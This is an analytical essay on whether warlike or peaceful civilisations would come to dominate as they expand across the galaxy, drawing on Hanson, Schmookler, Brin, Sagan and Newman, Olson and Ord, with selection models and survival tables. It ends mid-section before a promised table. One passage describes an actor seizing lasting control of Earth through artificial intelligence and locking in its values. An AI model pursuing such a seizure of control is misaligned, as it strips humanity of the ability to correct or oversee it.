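# Would a warlike civilisation outcompete a peaceful one, and what would that tell us about expanding intelligences?

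## What the question asks and how selection works

Suppose two civilisations arise on planets far apart, and each begins to settle the star systems around it. As they expand, the two settled regions grow towards each other. One civilisation is ready to attack to gain territory, while the other will defend itself but starts no wars. Who holds the territory millions of years later? Economists, philosophers and physicists have written about versions of this question, partly to judge what sort of extraterrestrial intelligence humanity might meet, and partly because the same reasoning applies to what humanity's descendants, or the machines they build, could become.

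Without fighting, each place goes to whoever gets there first, and a boundary forms where the two waves of settlement meet. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, studied this boundary for any expansion speed, distance and starting time. He found that almost any plausible sighting of another expanding civilisation implies some limit on the observer's own future growth. If both sides set out at the same moment, one at 99% of the speed of light and the other at 80%, the faster side gets about 55% of the distance between their homes. Starting late also reduces a side's territory. A readiness to attack changes the outcome only if it moves the boundary, by force or by threat, or keeps the peaceful side from ever reaching it.

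### Warlike, expansionist and ruthless

Writing on this subject often runs several kinds of aggression together. Scientific American's *Galactic Extremism*, for example, suggested that extremism or an existential threat, and minds "more ruthless" than the average of their species, might be what drives expansion across interstellar space. That is possible. But it is a guess about which traits occur together, and nobody can examine the guess while one word covers all of them. Three words need to stay apart:

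- warlike: ready to start violent conflict to gain territory, resources or security;
- expansionist: inclined to settle new territory quickly, whether or not this involves attacking anyone;
- ruthless: willing to use any means that works, including deceit and harm to others.

A civilisation that sends ships to every empty star within reach and never attacks anyone is expansionist but neither warlike nor ruthless. One that stays at home and occasionally bombards its neighbour out of fear is warlike but not expansionist. A ruthless civilisation may keep the peace for a very long time, as long as it would lose more from war than it would gain, and attack when that changes. Ruthlessness describes how a civilisation pursues its final goals, whatever they are. A civilisation could want nothing except a great number of happy lives and still lie to its neighbours to get room for them.

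### Own weapons, empty space and rivals

The word "outcompete" needs the same care, since a civilisation faces at least three different contests.

A civilisation has to survive its own weapons, whether or not it has an outside rival. *Xenology*, a survey of ideas about extraterrestrial life, quotes the biologist E. O. Wilson, who observed that hyenas, lions and langur monkeys kill their own kind far more often than humans do, and suspected that hamadryas baboons with nuclear weapons "would destroy the world in a week". This is only a conjecture about baboons, but the mechanism is clear enough. A species may live for a million years with a level of violence that becomes fatal once it has bombs.

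Settling empty space is different because there is nobody to fight. Success depends on how fast the ships travel, how soon a new settlement sends out more of them, and how many arrive in working order. In *The Great Filter*, an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to reproduce end up outnumbered by the others.

Expanding quickly benefits a civilisation mainly where another might take the territory first. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that the region humanity could ever reach shrinks by about one part in five billion of its volume each year, so a delay of a million years would put about 0.02% of its galaxies out of reach. A civilisation alone in that region therefore has little reason to hurry, and even a minute gain in safety or in the speed of its ships would justify waiting.

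The remaining contest is the fight with a rival, where weapons, industry, distance and allies decide the outcome. A trait that helps in this contest can do damage in the others. Readiness to strike first may win a border war between two civilisations, but among the nations of a single planet it may lead them to destroy one another before they meet a rival. Caution improves a civilisation's odds of surviving its own inventions but loses open land to faster settlers. It therefore means little to say that aggression wins without specifying the trait and the contest.

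### What selection requires

Selection makes heritable traits more common when they help their bearers survive, spread or win. It needs variation, inheritance, differences in success caused by the trait itself, and enough rounds for those differences to add up. None of these conditions can be assumed to hold for civilisations.

Variation can exist between civilisations that arose separately and among the settlements of a single one. Distance favours variation among settlements. Olson's later paper, *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), shows that when a civilisation expands at high speed, settlements in much of its final territory are too far away ever to send a signal back to the home galaxy. The founders could not learn that one of these settlements had departed from their plans, let alone correct it. Copying errors may add to the variety.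 *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* repeats Chyba's suggestion that self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them onward, might evolve to prey on each other.

However, a civilisation's values or institutions might become locked in, meaning that later competition cannot change them. If this happens before the first ships leave, every settlement shares them, and selection can act only on differences between civilisations.

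Inheritance means that a daughter settlement resembles its parent. This is easy to imagine for a probe with a stored blueprint but less certain for a culture. Ord warns that values could drift so far over billions of years that one might fairly say new civilisations had replaced the old one. Such drift supplies variation but weakens inheritance. If a warlike settlement's colonies turn out peaceful as often as not, it does not pass on any advantage it gained from being warlike.

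Whether a trait brings success depends on the rules its bearers live under. In Hanson (2008), the future mix of "personalities" depends on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate during a crucial period. He notes that creatures coordinate within a tribe, but that tribes and species compete with little coordination, and that this uncoordinated competition lets biologists use selection to predict behaviour. A government that could enforce common rules on all its settlements might remove whatever advantage the aggressive ones had.

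### Why the number of rounds matters

A small calculation gives a feeling for the last condition. Let a lineage (a settlement and all its descendants) begin with a share p of the total, and let it grow by a factor 1 + s relative to everyone else in each generation. Then:

share after n generations = p(1 + s)ⁿ ÷ (p(1 + s)ⁿ + 1 − p)

Suppose a lineage starts with 1% of the total and grows 1% faster per generation than the rest. Its ratio to the others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. After 50 generations the lineage has about 1.6% of the total, an increase an observer might well overlook. It reaches half after about 462 generations and 99% after about 924.

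| Advantage per generation | Share after 50 generations | Share after 500 generations | Generations needed to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.05% | 1.6% | about 4,600 |
| 1% | 1.6% | 59% | about 462 |
| 10% | 54% | almost 100% | about 48 |

Making the advantage ten times larger has about the same effect as having ten times as many rounds, so anyone who claims that aggression will take over has to address both.

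The calculation applies much better to lineages within one civilisation than to wars between civilisations. Civilisations that arose separately do not descend from one another, and their meeting is close to a single round of selection. Suppose that half of all civilisations are warlike and that each ends up with twice as much territory as a peaceful one. The warlike civilisations then hold two thirds of the territory. If only 1% of civilisations are warlike, the same advantage gives them about 2%. In a single round, a slight advantage changes very little, and even with a large one the result depends heavily on the starting proportions.

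### Light speed and self-replicating probes

No ship or signal can travel faster than light. Sending a question from the Milky Way to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, and getting an answer would take some five million years. Warnings also come late. If a civilisation spreads at half the speed of light, Ord notes, its outer edge has already covered half the distance to an observer by the time the observer first sees it. Central command is hardly practical over such distances. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) starts from this limit in its model of selection at the frontier, the outer edge of a spreading wave of settlement.

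Most work on the subject assumes that machines do the settling. An article on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, traces the idea to Ronald Bracewell, who in 1960 proposed sending physical probes to other stars instead of radio signals, and to Frank Tipler, who in 1980 proposed that such probes could copy themselves. Tipler's point was that the builders would have to pay for only a few probes, enough for at least one to copy itself in another star system, and the copies would build the rest from local material.

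The galaxy is about 10 billion years old. Estimates of the time needed to fill it in this way run from 4 million to 300 million years, according to *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011). Centauri Dreams reports a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright that a wave of probes could reach every star within 2 billion years, even at the speed of the Voyager spacecraft.

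Nobody has built such a machine. Robert Freitas published a detailed design in 1980, whose replicating part would weigh 500 tons and take 500 years to copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, assume a replicator of 30 grams, noting that an acorn of about a gram already builds a large structure out of soil and sunlight. They consider launches at 50%, 80% and 99% of the speed of light, and conclude that about six hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to begin settling the entire reachable universe. They base this on what known physics permits and what future engineers could plausibly achieve. This makes a strong case that settlement on this scale is possible, but a much weaker one that any particular civilisation will attempt it.

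The number of rounds of selection depends on how settlers spread. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's model, in which settlers make short hops over many generations, with long-range settlement, which takes few generations. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so a wave that crosses it in hops of ten light years goes through about 10,000 generations. In the simple model above, even an advantage of 0.1% would be enough to take a lineage from 1% of the total to more than 99% in that time. If one star system instead launches probes directly at every galaxy within reach, each of those galaxies is only one generation from the founders, and selection between galaxies could leave a trait with the same advantage rare.

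### A finite region to compete for

Kardashev's scale sorts civilisations by whether they can use the power of a planet (type I), a star (type II) or a whole galaxy (type III). Ord puts these levels at about 2×10¹⁷, 4×10²⁶ and 4×10³⁷ watts, while humanity now controls about 1.2×10¹³ watts. A civilisation that has filled its galaxy therefore has about 100 billion times as much power as one with a single star.

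The expansion of the universe limits how far a civilisation can spread beyond its own galaxy. Space between distant groups of galaxies is stretching at an accelerating rate, so a ship or light ray sent towards a distant enough target will never reach it. Ord calls the part that humanity can still influence the affectable universe. It has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those astronomers can currently observe. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already outside it. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) explains that the light they emit today will never arrive here.

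Because volume grows with the cube of distance, ships limited to 10% of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter that ships near light speed could. In about 150 billion years, each group of galaxies will be out of reach of every other, so civilisations will be able to compete only for their own group. The Milky Way's group has 55 galaxies.

Two civilisations that exist now and are more than 33 billion light years apart will never compete for anything. These limits assume that the energy accelerating the universe's expansion stays constant, which Ord does not regard as settled. If the acceleration stopped, the limit on reachable galaxies would disappear, and in a large enough universe every lasting, expanding civilisation would eventually meet others on all sides.

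### The positions in dispute

The selection argument holds that competition among civilisations leaves the aggressive ones in control of most resources. One opposing view is that aggressors tend to destroy themselves before they can spread (a self-destruction filter), or that others stop them. Another is that peaceful civilisations can copy whatever works for their rivals, as in Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, and so keep both their values and their share of resources.

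## The case that aggressive expanders come to dominate

The selection argument combines several claims that could be true or false separately, so it helps to write them out:

1. Several civilisations, or several independent settlements of one civilisation, seek more space and resources than they can all have.
2. They differ in how ready they are to start violent conflict.
3. Rivals meet while each is still within reach of the other's weapons. *(about conflict)*
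4. An attack can succeed, and it costs less than it gains. *(about conflict)*
5. Winners keep what they take for long enough to grow from it. *(about conflict)*
6. The winners' colonies and descendants inherit their readiness to fight.
7. All this happens often enough for the differences to add up.

If all seven hold, warlike civilisations end up controlling most of the resources.

Without its premises about conflict, the argument would show only that expansionist civilisations, which settle quickly, end up with most of the territory. That may well be true even if nobody ever attacks anybody. The stronger conclusion, that warlike civilisations dominate, also requires that rivals meet, attacks can succeed, winners keep their gains, and descendants inherit the warlike trait. If each of these four claims independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would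 be only about 41%.

### Schmookler's parable of the tribes

Schmookler (1984), in *The Parable of the Tribes*, applied the conflict argument to human history. He wanted to explain why ten thousand years of people choosing what suited them had produced so much bondage and war. His explanation starts with farming. Hunter-gatherer bands lived on what nature provided, which kept them small and fairly alike. Farming removed that limit, and societies could grow until they ran into one another. Each then had to either stop growing or take its neighbour's land, and there was no higher authority to prevent them from taking it.

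Schmookler then imagines several tribes living within reach of one another. All of them choose peace except one, which wants to conquer. For its neighbours he sees four possible outcomes:

- destruction: the aggressor kills the people and seizes their land;
- absorption: the aggressor subjugates them and reshapes their society to serve it;
- withdrawal: they flee to some poor and inaccessible place, and the aggressor takes their old home;
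- imitation: they defend themselves successfully, but to do so they have to become more like the aggressor.

Power spreads in every case. A single ambitious tribe can force all the others into a struggle for power, so no tribe can secure peace just by choosing it.

Schmookler defines power as the ability to get one's way against the will of others, which covers much more than a taste for war. He writes that the warlike may eliminate the pacifistic, but he also expects many other kinds of society to prevail, such as those that work iron, ride horses or have strong central leadership. A tribe that raises an army, guards its border and never attacks anyone has imitated the aggressor's power while remaining peaceful in the sense used here. The parable is therefore a better argument that competition produces well-armed societies than that it produces warlike ones. Schmookler also argues that the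 long struggle would eventually favour peoples whose hunger for power exceeds their material needs. That would be selection for a warlike character, but it does not follow from the four outcomes alone.

He also describes the process as slow. Weak societies may live beside strong ones for centuries before the strong turn on them, as the Romans did in Italy. Even then, the victor's way of life may not spread with its territory. Schmookler observes that wars among Europe's industrial powers did little to change the culture of the conquered. He expects conquest to transform the losers mainly where the victor won because its culture was better at generating power. He also does not regard power as the only force in history, and gives antibiotics and the idea of liberty as examples of things that can spread because people want them.

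The lack of a common authority carries over to space easily enough, but the assumption that the tribes live within reach of one another is harder to transfer. Schmookler's refugees withdraw to bad land, whereas settlers fleeing an interstellar aggressor might find empty star systems as good as those they left, and a pursuer with equally fast ships would not catch them on the way.

### Brin's deadly probes

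The aggressor in the parable has to keep conquering, but the physicist and novelist David Brin considered a case in which it might need to act only once. *The 'Great Silence'* (Brin, 1983) catalogues the factors that bear on whether humanity should expect contact with extraterrestrial intelligence. One explanation for the silence, the absence of any sign of others, is that somebody released what Brin calls deadly probes, which replicate themselves, seek out other life and destroy it. In *Xenology* he compares them to the "Berserkers" of Fred Saberhagen's science fiction and notes that a civilisation might release such machines by accident.

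The idea draws its force from a principle that Brin named non-exclusiveness. As Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) puts it, alien species will not all behave the same way. Most of them may be harmless, but this is little comfort if a single exception is enough. If each of n civilisations has an independent chance q of launching deadly probes, then:

chance of at least one launch = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

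If each civilisation has a one in a thousand chance of launching, the chance of at least one launch is about 1% with ten civilisations, 63% with a thousand, and more than 99% with five thousand. The consequences would spread quickly by astronomical standards, since ships travelling close to the speed of light could fill the galaxy in 150,000 years, according to Centauri Dreams.

Hanson finds it hard to understand why such probes would not also colonise. A probe that destroys its rivals and then settles their systems gains material for further copies, so if both kinds existed, probes that settle should outnumber those that only destroy. However, a galaxy full of settling machines would probably not look empty, and the deadly probes were supposed to explain why ours does.

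Using the probes as evidence for the selection argument raises a further difficulty. Deadly probes would let one hostile or careless civilisation decide what happens to all the others, but that civilisation might not prosper. If its machines sterilise the galaxy and settle none of it, it has removed its competitors without gaining any territory, and if it released the machines by accident, it may have removed itself too.

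An early start could also favour peace. At the end of his paper, reproduced in Science Frontiers, Brin suggests that a long-lived early species might have passed on to later spacefaring peoples a tradition of respect for life's hidden potential. The silence we observe might then come from older civilisations keeping quiet to avoid disturbing younger ones.

### Hanson's race for empty sites

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) contains the most explicit mathematics in this part of the debate. It describes a wave of settlement in which seeds spread between oases. A seed is anything that can cross space and found a colony, and an oasis is a site with resources, such as a star. Nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before reaching it, so the first seed to land gets it.

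The model then follows one colony through a generation:

- The colony grows for s years and accumulates resources R.
- Each seed costs C, so the colony can launch R ÷ C of them.
- Dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy seeds in flight. Let A be the number that must set out for one, on average, to arrive. It rises with the distance x.
- The average number of arrivals per colony is therefore G = R ÷ (C × A).
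- At flight speed v the journey takes x ÷ v years, so a full generation takes T = s + x ÷ v.

The lineage advances a distance x in every period T, so its speed is x ÷ T. The frontier moves at the highest speed at which each colony still replaces itself (G is at least one).

Lineages at the front should only just replace themselves. However much a colony there grows and however many seeds it launches, so many die between the stars that on average only one survives to found another colony. To see why, suppose two seeds from each leading colony reached a new oasis. A colony could then launch a little earlier, or aim a little farther, and still leave one successor. Any lineage that did this would take the next sites first, and the former leaders would no longer be at the front. Lineages could keep getting ahead this way until the surplus was gone.

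In a made-up example of the trade-off, every hop is 50 light years long and every seed flies at half the speed of light. A new colony starts with enough resources for one seed and doubles them every ten years. Half of the seeds in flight are lost every five light years, so only one in 1,024 completes the journey. After 100 years the colony has enough resources for 1,024 seeds and launches them. One arrives 100 years later, so the lineage has moved 50 light years in 200 years, an average of a quarter of the speed of light.

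A more patient colony waits 110 years and launches 2,048 seeds, of which two arrive. Its lineage doubles in each generation, but each generation takes 210 years. After 4,000 years the hurried lineage is 1,000 light years out and the patient one about 952, almost a full hop behind. The patient lineage's seeds therefore keep arriving at sites that others have already settled.

Losses on this scale make tough seeds very valuable. If the risk per light year is constant and only one plain seed in a trillion gets through, a seed that faces half that risk has a one in a million chance. Each tougher seed is then worth a million plain ones, so Hanson's colonists would put far more resources into making it.

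No colony in Hanson's model attacks another. Hanson states that he neglects differences in the resources needed to defend an oasis against new arrivals, and he does not model what happens when two waves from different origins collide. Speed spreads, along with the traits that support it, such as durable seeds and good timing. With nobody to fight, competition at the frontier works against putting resources into war. In the example above, a colony that put half its resources into weapons would need ten more years to gather the resources for its 1,024 seeds. It would fall behind just as the patient colony does, but without gaining a second surviving seed.

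Hanson likens the outcome to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the trunks. Colonists take the resources that allow rapid growth and move on. He uses this to explain how a wave of colonists might once have passed through our part of space. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that matter around each one intercepts less than 1% of its light. This is puzzling if colonists wanted all the energy they could get, but less so if large projects to capture starlight return the resources put into them too slowly. Astronomers could also look for other consequences of the model, including a wall of recent settlement far away and a local shortage of the resources that support the fastest growth.

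The title suggests enormous waste, but the paper doesn't estimate what share of resources the race consumes. A simple contest shows how large that share could be. Two settlements each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second one, which they divide in proportion to what each spends on the race. Each does best by spending half of what it owns. They then split the second galaxy equally, as they could have agreed to do without spending anything. This result depends on extra spending continuing to win extra territory, which it may not do once ships are close to the speed of light. Raising a ship from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes about three and a half times the energy and makes it less than 1% faster.

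### Life behind the frontier

Most of a settled region eventually lies far behind its frontier, so those leading the expansion may differ in character from most of the population. Hanson's 2008 chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* describes both groups as they might be a million years from now. He claims only that there is at least a 5% chance that his assumptions apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants.

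Colonies at the leading edge are poor despite their superb technology. They devote almost nothing to luxuries and exploit their oases without regard for what they leave behind. They probably have little to do with one another, because each seed can choose among empty sites with little risk that a competitor will arrive first.

In Hanson's picture, violence occurs mostly in the crowded zone behind the leading colonists. The best oases there are gone, and a seed may arrive to find another already growing at its destination. Colonists who drop back into this zone respond by sending more seeds over shorter distances at lower speeds, and by investing more in observation, manoeuvring and fighting. They may fight over newly occupied oases. Hanson also thinks parasites and predators could live off the colonising lineages, though he does not work out their ecology.

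The same crowding rewards cooperation. Hanson describes "threads" of allied colonists whose descendants follow one another outwards. Members of a thread avoid aiming at the same oasis and keep predators and outsiders away, and a thread that does this well gradually takes up more of the frontier. Its members could be gentle with one another and hostile to everyone else, or just well organised and hard to rob.

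Conquest plays little part in Hanson's chapter because he assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need to capture it. Long-range weapons might destroy an oasis with little effort, but the attacker would not gain its resources. The feasibility of attack needs separate treatment. If Hanson's assumption is wrong, the warlike could move into the developed interior, and the selection argument would be much stronger.

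Under this assumption, early settlers can hold their sites indefinitely. In the 1998 model, the region behind the frontier is nearly empty because everyone hurries after the leaders. According to the later chapter, a lineage could occasionally leave a few colonists behind without losing much speed. These "stay-put" colonists would develop their oasis, repopulate deserted ones nearby, and soon fill almost the whole region. The race selects only weakly against leaving them behind, so the colonists' habits could be almost arbitrary, the result of quirks in how their ancestors encoded behaviour.

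This limits what we can infer from selection at the frontier about who will eventually own most resources. If we treat the galaxy as a flat disc with a radius of 50,000 light years, and the racing zone is 100 light years deep, that zone covers about 0.4% of the disc when the wave reaches the rim. People in the other 99.6% may descend from fast settlers and have kept some of their character, but they no longer face the pressure that produced it. Over long periods, selection in the interior might favour those who survive well and use material efficiently.

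### Whether the fastest settlers would also be violent

Selection for speed could still produce a violent galaxy if the people most eager to expand were also the most violent. The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf gave a reason to expect this in Scientific American in 2019. He doubts that population growth pushes civilisations outwards. He argues that Genghis Khan, the Romans and the British already had resources when they began building their empires, and expanded because they wanted more rather than because they had run out of room. He suspects that crossing interstellar space may take empire-building and zealotry.

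Scharf also warns against what he calls the monocultural fallacy, the assumption that all members of a species think alike. If natural selection operates everywhere, every species will contain unusual individuals and groups, some more ruthless and more devoted to an idea than the rest. Such a group might launch an interstellar expedition, and its colonies would then descend from extremists while the moderate majority stayed home. This selection would happen in one step, at departure, rather than over thousands of generations.

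One weakness of the historical comparison is that the empires on his list expanded into inhabited land, so they could hardly grow without conquest. Settling an empty star system takes persistence and money, but it does not require harming anyone. Scharf also suggests that a species might leave a planet with an unstable orbit for fear of extinction, which is no sign of aggression. Even zealous colonists would have to pass their zeal on to their descendants for a very long time before it affected the whole galaxy.

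A ruthless civilisation might overtake others without fighting them if the most powerful technology required something the others refused to do. For example, if the only way to reach that technology were to run enormous numbers of computations that suffer, civilisations that cared enough about suffering would refuse, and those that did not would overtake them. If there were other routes, the civilisations that refused could take one of those with little disadvantage. Nobody knows whether such alternatives exist.

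### Selection within and between civilisations

A civilisation that treats settlement as a goal in itself will presumably settle more than one that regards it as pollution of space. Almost by definition, expansionist values will govern more territory, other things being equal. Hanson expects distant parts of an expanding civilisation to vary greatly in language and bodily form, but much less in choices that would put them at a strong reproductive disadvantage. The strength of this selection is difficult to estimate and depends on whether it acts within civilisations or between them.

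Selection for expansionism can be strong within a civilisation if values drift over many generations. Without drift, a mature civilisation would be only about as expansionist as its most expansionist first colonists.

The contest for dominance may be decided before anyone settles other stars. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes three points at which one actor might take lasting control: on Earth, through artificial intelligence or self-replicating machines; in the solar system, through a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun; and in the galaxy, through interstellar settlement. The essay argues that the first two matter most. In its example, the collectors help mine material for more collectors, and their total area grows about eighty-fold in four years. A rival starting then would need about $40 billion to match an initial investment of $500 million. These are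 rough figures for an industry that does not exist, but they show how a short lead could become permanent.

If such a winner also locked in its values, one early contest would matter more than all the later competition to settle other stars. That competition could not reverse the result, whether the winner was warlike or peaceful.

Between civilisations the effect is probably weak. They go through few rounds of selection, and they may not differ much in speed. If known physics lets even a mildly expansionist civilisation send ships at 99% of the speed of light, a fanatical one that reaches 99.9% gains very little. If both started at the same time from homes far apart, the fanatical one would cover 50.2% of the distance between them before they met. A large difference in territory would need another cause, such as a much earlier start, a refusal by one side to expand at all, or a successful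 attack.

Civilisations that want something other than expansion can also foresee the race for territory. One devoted to art or happiness may decide to settle first and pursue its real aims afterwards. Its behaviour at the frontier would then be hard to distinguish from that of a civilisation that wanted only territory.

Competition within a civilisation can even weaken it against rivals. Settlements that use their surplus to fight one another cannot also use it to build ships. If warlike settlements take over one civilisation while its neighbour keeps internal peace, the neighbour may reach the empty systems between them first.

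## The case that peaceful civilisations last longer

Internal war can slow a civilisation's settlement of space, and with powerful enough weapons it can end the civilisation before any ships leave. In 1983, the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman used this danger to argue that settlers would tend to be peaceful, in a paper opposing Tipler's views on self-replicating probes. In the passage that Hanson quotes, they reason that societies devoted to territory and aggression do not survive long once they have apocalyptic weapons, and that the survivors have had to learn to live with other groups in mutual respect. They conclude that only these survivors last long enough to settle much of the galaxy, and that they are the societies "least likely to engage in aggressive galactic imperialism".

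This self-destruction filter works if civilisations wait at home long enough for the violent ones to die out while the restrained ones survive. It does not depend on thousands of generations of colonies.

### How long the wait has to be

Much depends on the length of the wait. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that violent and restrained civilisations start out equally common, and that a violent one has a 0.1% chance of destroying itself in any year and a restrained one a 0.01% chance.

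| Years between the first such weapons and the first interstellar settlements | Violent civilisations surviving | Restrained civilisations surviving | Restrained survivors for each violent one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 74% | 97% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 37% | about 8,100 |

The filter removes nearly all violent civilisations within 10,000 years, but very few within the first 300. Once a civilisation has settlements around several stars, a single war is much less likely to destroy all of them.

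Newman and Sagan (1978) expected a long wait before interstellar colonisation, partly because of the expense. They suggested in *Galactic Civilizations* that a colony ship able to cross interstellar space safely might cost substantially more than the whole Earth produces in a year. The 30-gram replicators that Armstrong and Sandberg consider would be far cheaper to launch. If such machines are feasible soon after the first nuclear weapons, a violent civilisation could have descendants around other stars before it destroys itself.

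Sagan and Newman also recognised that their condition is demanding, because restraint has to hold "with very high precision" for every state and every individual. A rough calculation supports this. To have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, a civilisation must keep its total risk of self-destruction below about 0.7 in a million per year. If a thousand groups can each build a fatal weapon, the average risk per group must stay below about 0.7 in a billion per year.

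Good character alone seems unlikely to keep a civilisation from destroying itself, since one deranged group or one accident would be enough. Strict control over who can build the weapons seems more likely to work. The surviving societies might therefore be heavily policed and not necessarily gentle.

Sagan wrote in a January 1983 letter to the New York Times, which The Planetary Report (1983) reprinted, that we do not know the motives of extraterrestrial civilisations, if they exist. In a later essay for Cato Unbound, *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life*, Brin calls Sagan's own motives plainly political and moral, but he agrees that a rash young species can bring disaster on itself.

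Brin adds a filter in which civilisations stagnate instead of dying. Most human societies with farming and metal tools became hierarchies ruled by hereditary owners and priests, who suppressed anything that might threaten their position. If this happens elsewhere, such rulers may never allow spaceflight. The societies that escape would be those that keep competition open and regulate it to prevent cheating, but we can infer little from this about how they would treat outsiders.

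If a technological species destroys itself, another may also evolve on the same planet. In *Xenology*, Brin observes that humanity may soon be able to destroy itself but could not exterminate mice, and that small mammals gave rise to a technological species within about 65 million years of the dinosaurs' extinction. Repeated attempts would increase the number of civilisations that pass the self-destruction filter, but would not change whether peaceful or warlike ones are more likely to pass it.

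### Peace at home and hostility abroad

The filter acts on wars within a civilisation, which can end through mutual respect or through conquest. If one state defeats and disarms all the others, the planet is safe from nuclear war between states, but the victorious government has learned that conquest works. Deterrence can also keep the peace for a long time between states that would attack if they could do so safely.

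Neither route gives a civilisation a reason to spare a weaker neighbour in space. A nuclear attack on the attacker's own planet may expose it to fallout, famine and retaliation, but an attack on a distant, poorly armed civilisation might carry little of that risk. Sagan and Newman's argument that civilisations that survive at home will respect outsiders therefore also has to assume that whatever prevents internal war applies to strangers. Evolutionary theorists call the opposite pattern, in which members of a group help one another and are hostile to everyone else, parochial altruism.

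Even a severe filter may let some violent civilisations through. Newman and Sagan use the conventional estimate of a million technical civilisations in the galaxy, though they call the assumptions behind it a semi-informed guess. If a million civilisations all faced the 10,000-year wait in the table, and half of them were violent, about 23 violent ones would survive, along with some 184,000 restrained ones.

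Whether 23 violent civilisations matter depends on how fast they spread compared with the others. Olson (2014) assumes that fast expanders come to control most of the universe's resources, even if other civilisations spread more slowly. He calls this strategy aggressive, but he defines it by how fast the frontier moves, so peaceful settlers could follow it too. If the 184,000 restrained civilisations mostly stay at home, a handful of violent expanders could take most of the galaxy. If many of the restrained ones expand just as quickly, the violent ones have to fight for territory.

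### Limits to growth

The astronomer Michael Papagiannis gave a different reason to expect peaceful settlers. In a 1984 passage that Hanson also quotes, he argued that the vast distances between stars confine every civilisation to a finite system, where material growth must eventually stop. He thought that only civilisations that replaced it with non-material goals would survive when growth stopped, and that these stable, "highly ethical and spiritual" civilisations would populate the whole galaxy in a cosmically short time.

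von Hoerner (1975), in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, argued that settling other worlds could not solve the problem of population growth, even with perfect technology. In his example, which Newman and Sagan repeat, a population growing at 2% a year grows about 22,000-fold in 500 years. To keep its planets no more crowded than the Earth of the 1970s, it would by then need every habitable planet within about 160 light years, and the boundary of its territory would have to be moving outwards at roughly the speed of light. After that, growth has to slow down, because a population growing by a fixed percentage eventually outruns any volume that expands at a fixed speed.

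This shows that population growth must slow, but a civilisation with a stable population may still want more territory and could send out a few ships each century for reasons unrelated to crowding. Centauri Dreams' *On Expansion into the Galaxy* (2005) reports that the physicist Claudius Gros questioned whether expansion is inevitable, since birth rates in industrialised countries are falling and people now give intellectual and emotional reasons for going into space. However, these reasons can also drive expansion. People have fought wars for non-material goals such as religious conversion and national glory.

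Newman and Sagan thought that long life might keep civilisations at home. If a society abolished ageing, accidents would become the main cause of death, and space travel is dangerous. Natural selection would then favour individuals who care deeply about staying alive, and the civilisation might become committed to stability and opposed to colonisation. This seems plausible for those who stay, but the colonies would descend from the few who left, as with Scharf's extremists.

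In Newman and Sagan's mathematical model, even a civilisation with zero population growth expands, though extremely slowly. They treat settlement as diffusion, like the spread of muskrats into new territory. Only worlds near the edge of the settled region send out colonists, and a new colony needs a long time to build up the resources to send its own. With modest population growth, the nearest civilisation would have to last about 33 million years for its settlers to reach Earth. With zero growth, it would have to last about 13 billion years, close to the age of the universe. Newman and Sagan conclude that other civilisations may be common but not have reached Earth yet.

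### Brin's objection to restrained settlers

Brin does not accept that older species will necessarily be wiser or more restrained than humanity. Even if a civilisation's founders are, he argues in *Xenology*, they cannot force their tradition on people who start distant colonies. Settlers who look after their worlds take longer to use them up and move on, so a "nucleus of selfishness" is likely to spread faster than a more careful society and eventually hold more territory.

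In Newman and Sagan's model, the speed of the frontier is proportional to the square root of the population growth rate, other things being equal. Settlers whose population grows a hundred times faster than their neighbours' therefore advance only ten times faster. This reduces the advantage that Brin describes but does not remove it.

A defender of Sagan and Newman could reply that selfish settlers will ruin themselves, and Brin gives some evidence for this. The people of Easter Island, he writes, destroyed their forest within a few generations, lost the wood they needed for boats, and were left with statues and warfare. He imagines a similar fate for the old, crowded systems deep inside a settled region. War between star systems would take too many resources, so people would fight over what their own system had. Those living in space could bombard a planet's cities with redirected asteroids.

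In this picture, self-destruction comes after settlement has begun, and violent settlers would keep reaching new systems while their older ones collapsed. They might hold only a thin shell of inhabited worlds at any time, but they would still have reached those worlds first. To prevent this, the restraint Sagan and Newman describe would have to last through every generation of colonists, and in the 1983 passage they explain only how it might arise before the colonists leave.

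### Neighbours who intervene

Restrained civilisations might instead act together to stop an aggressor. The astrophysicist Steven Soter proposed in his "cosmic quarantine" hypothesis that established civilisations would contain any newcomer that set out to conquer the galaxy. Newman and Sagan had earlier considered a stricter arrangement, in which a civilisation millions of years ahead of ours dominates the galaxy and enforces a "Codex Galactica" forbidding others to colonise or contact inhabited planets.

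In 2013, Janne Korhonen, then a graduate student in economics at Aalto University in Finland, made the more modest argument that neighbouring civilisations might see an attack and join the war against the attacker to protect their own interests, according to Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* (2016). Even without galactic law, this risk can deter an attacker that does not know who is watching.

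The neighbours need time to respond, however. Light from the start of an expansion crosses a distance of 10,000 light years in 10,000 years. Ships at half the speed of light take 20,000 years, so an observer at that distance has 10,000 years of warning. In general:

warning time = distance ÷ speed of the expansion − distance ÷ speed of light

The table applies this to three speeds. Its last column assumes that the observer notices the expansion at once and immediately sends ships at 99% of the speed of light.

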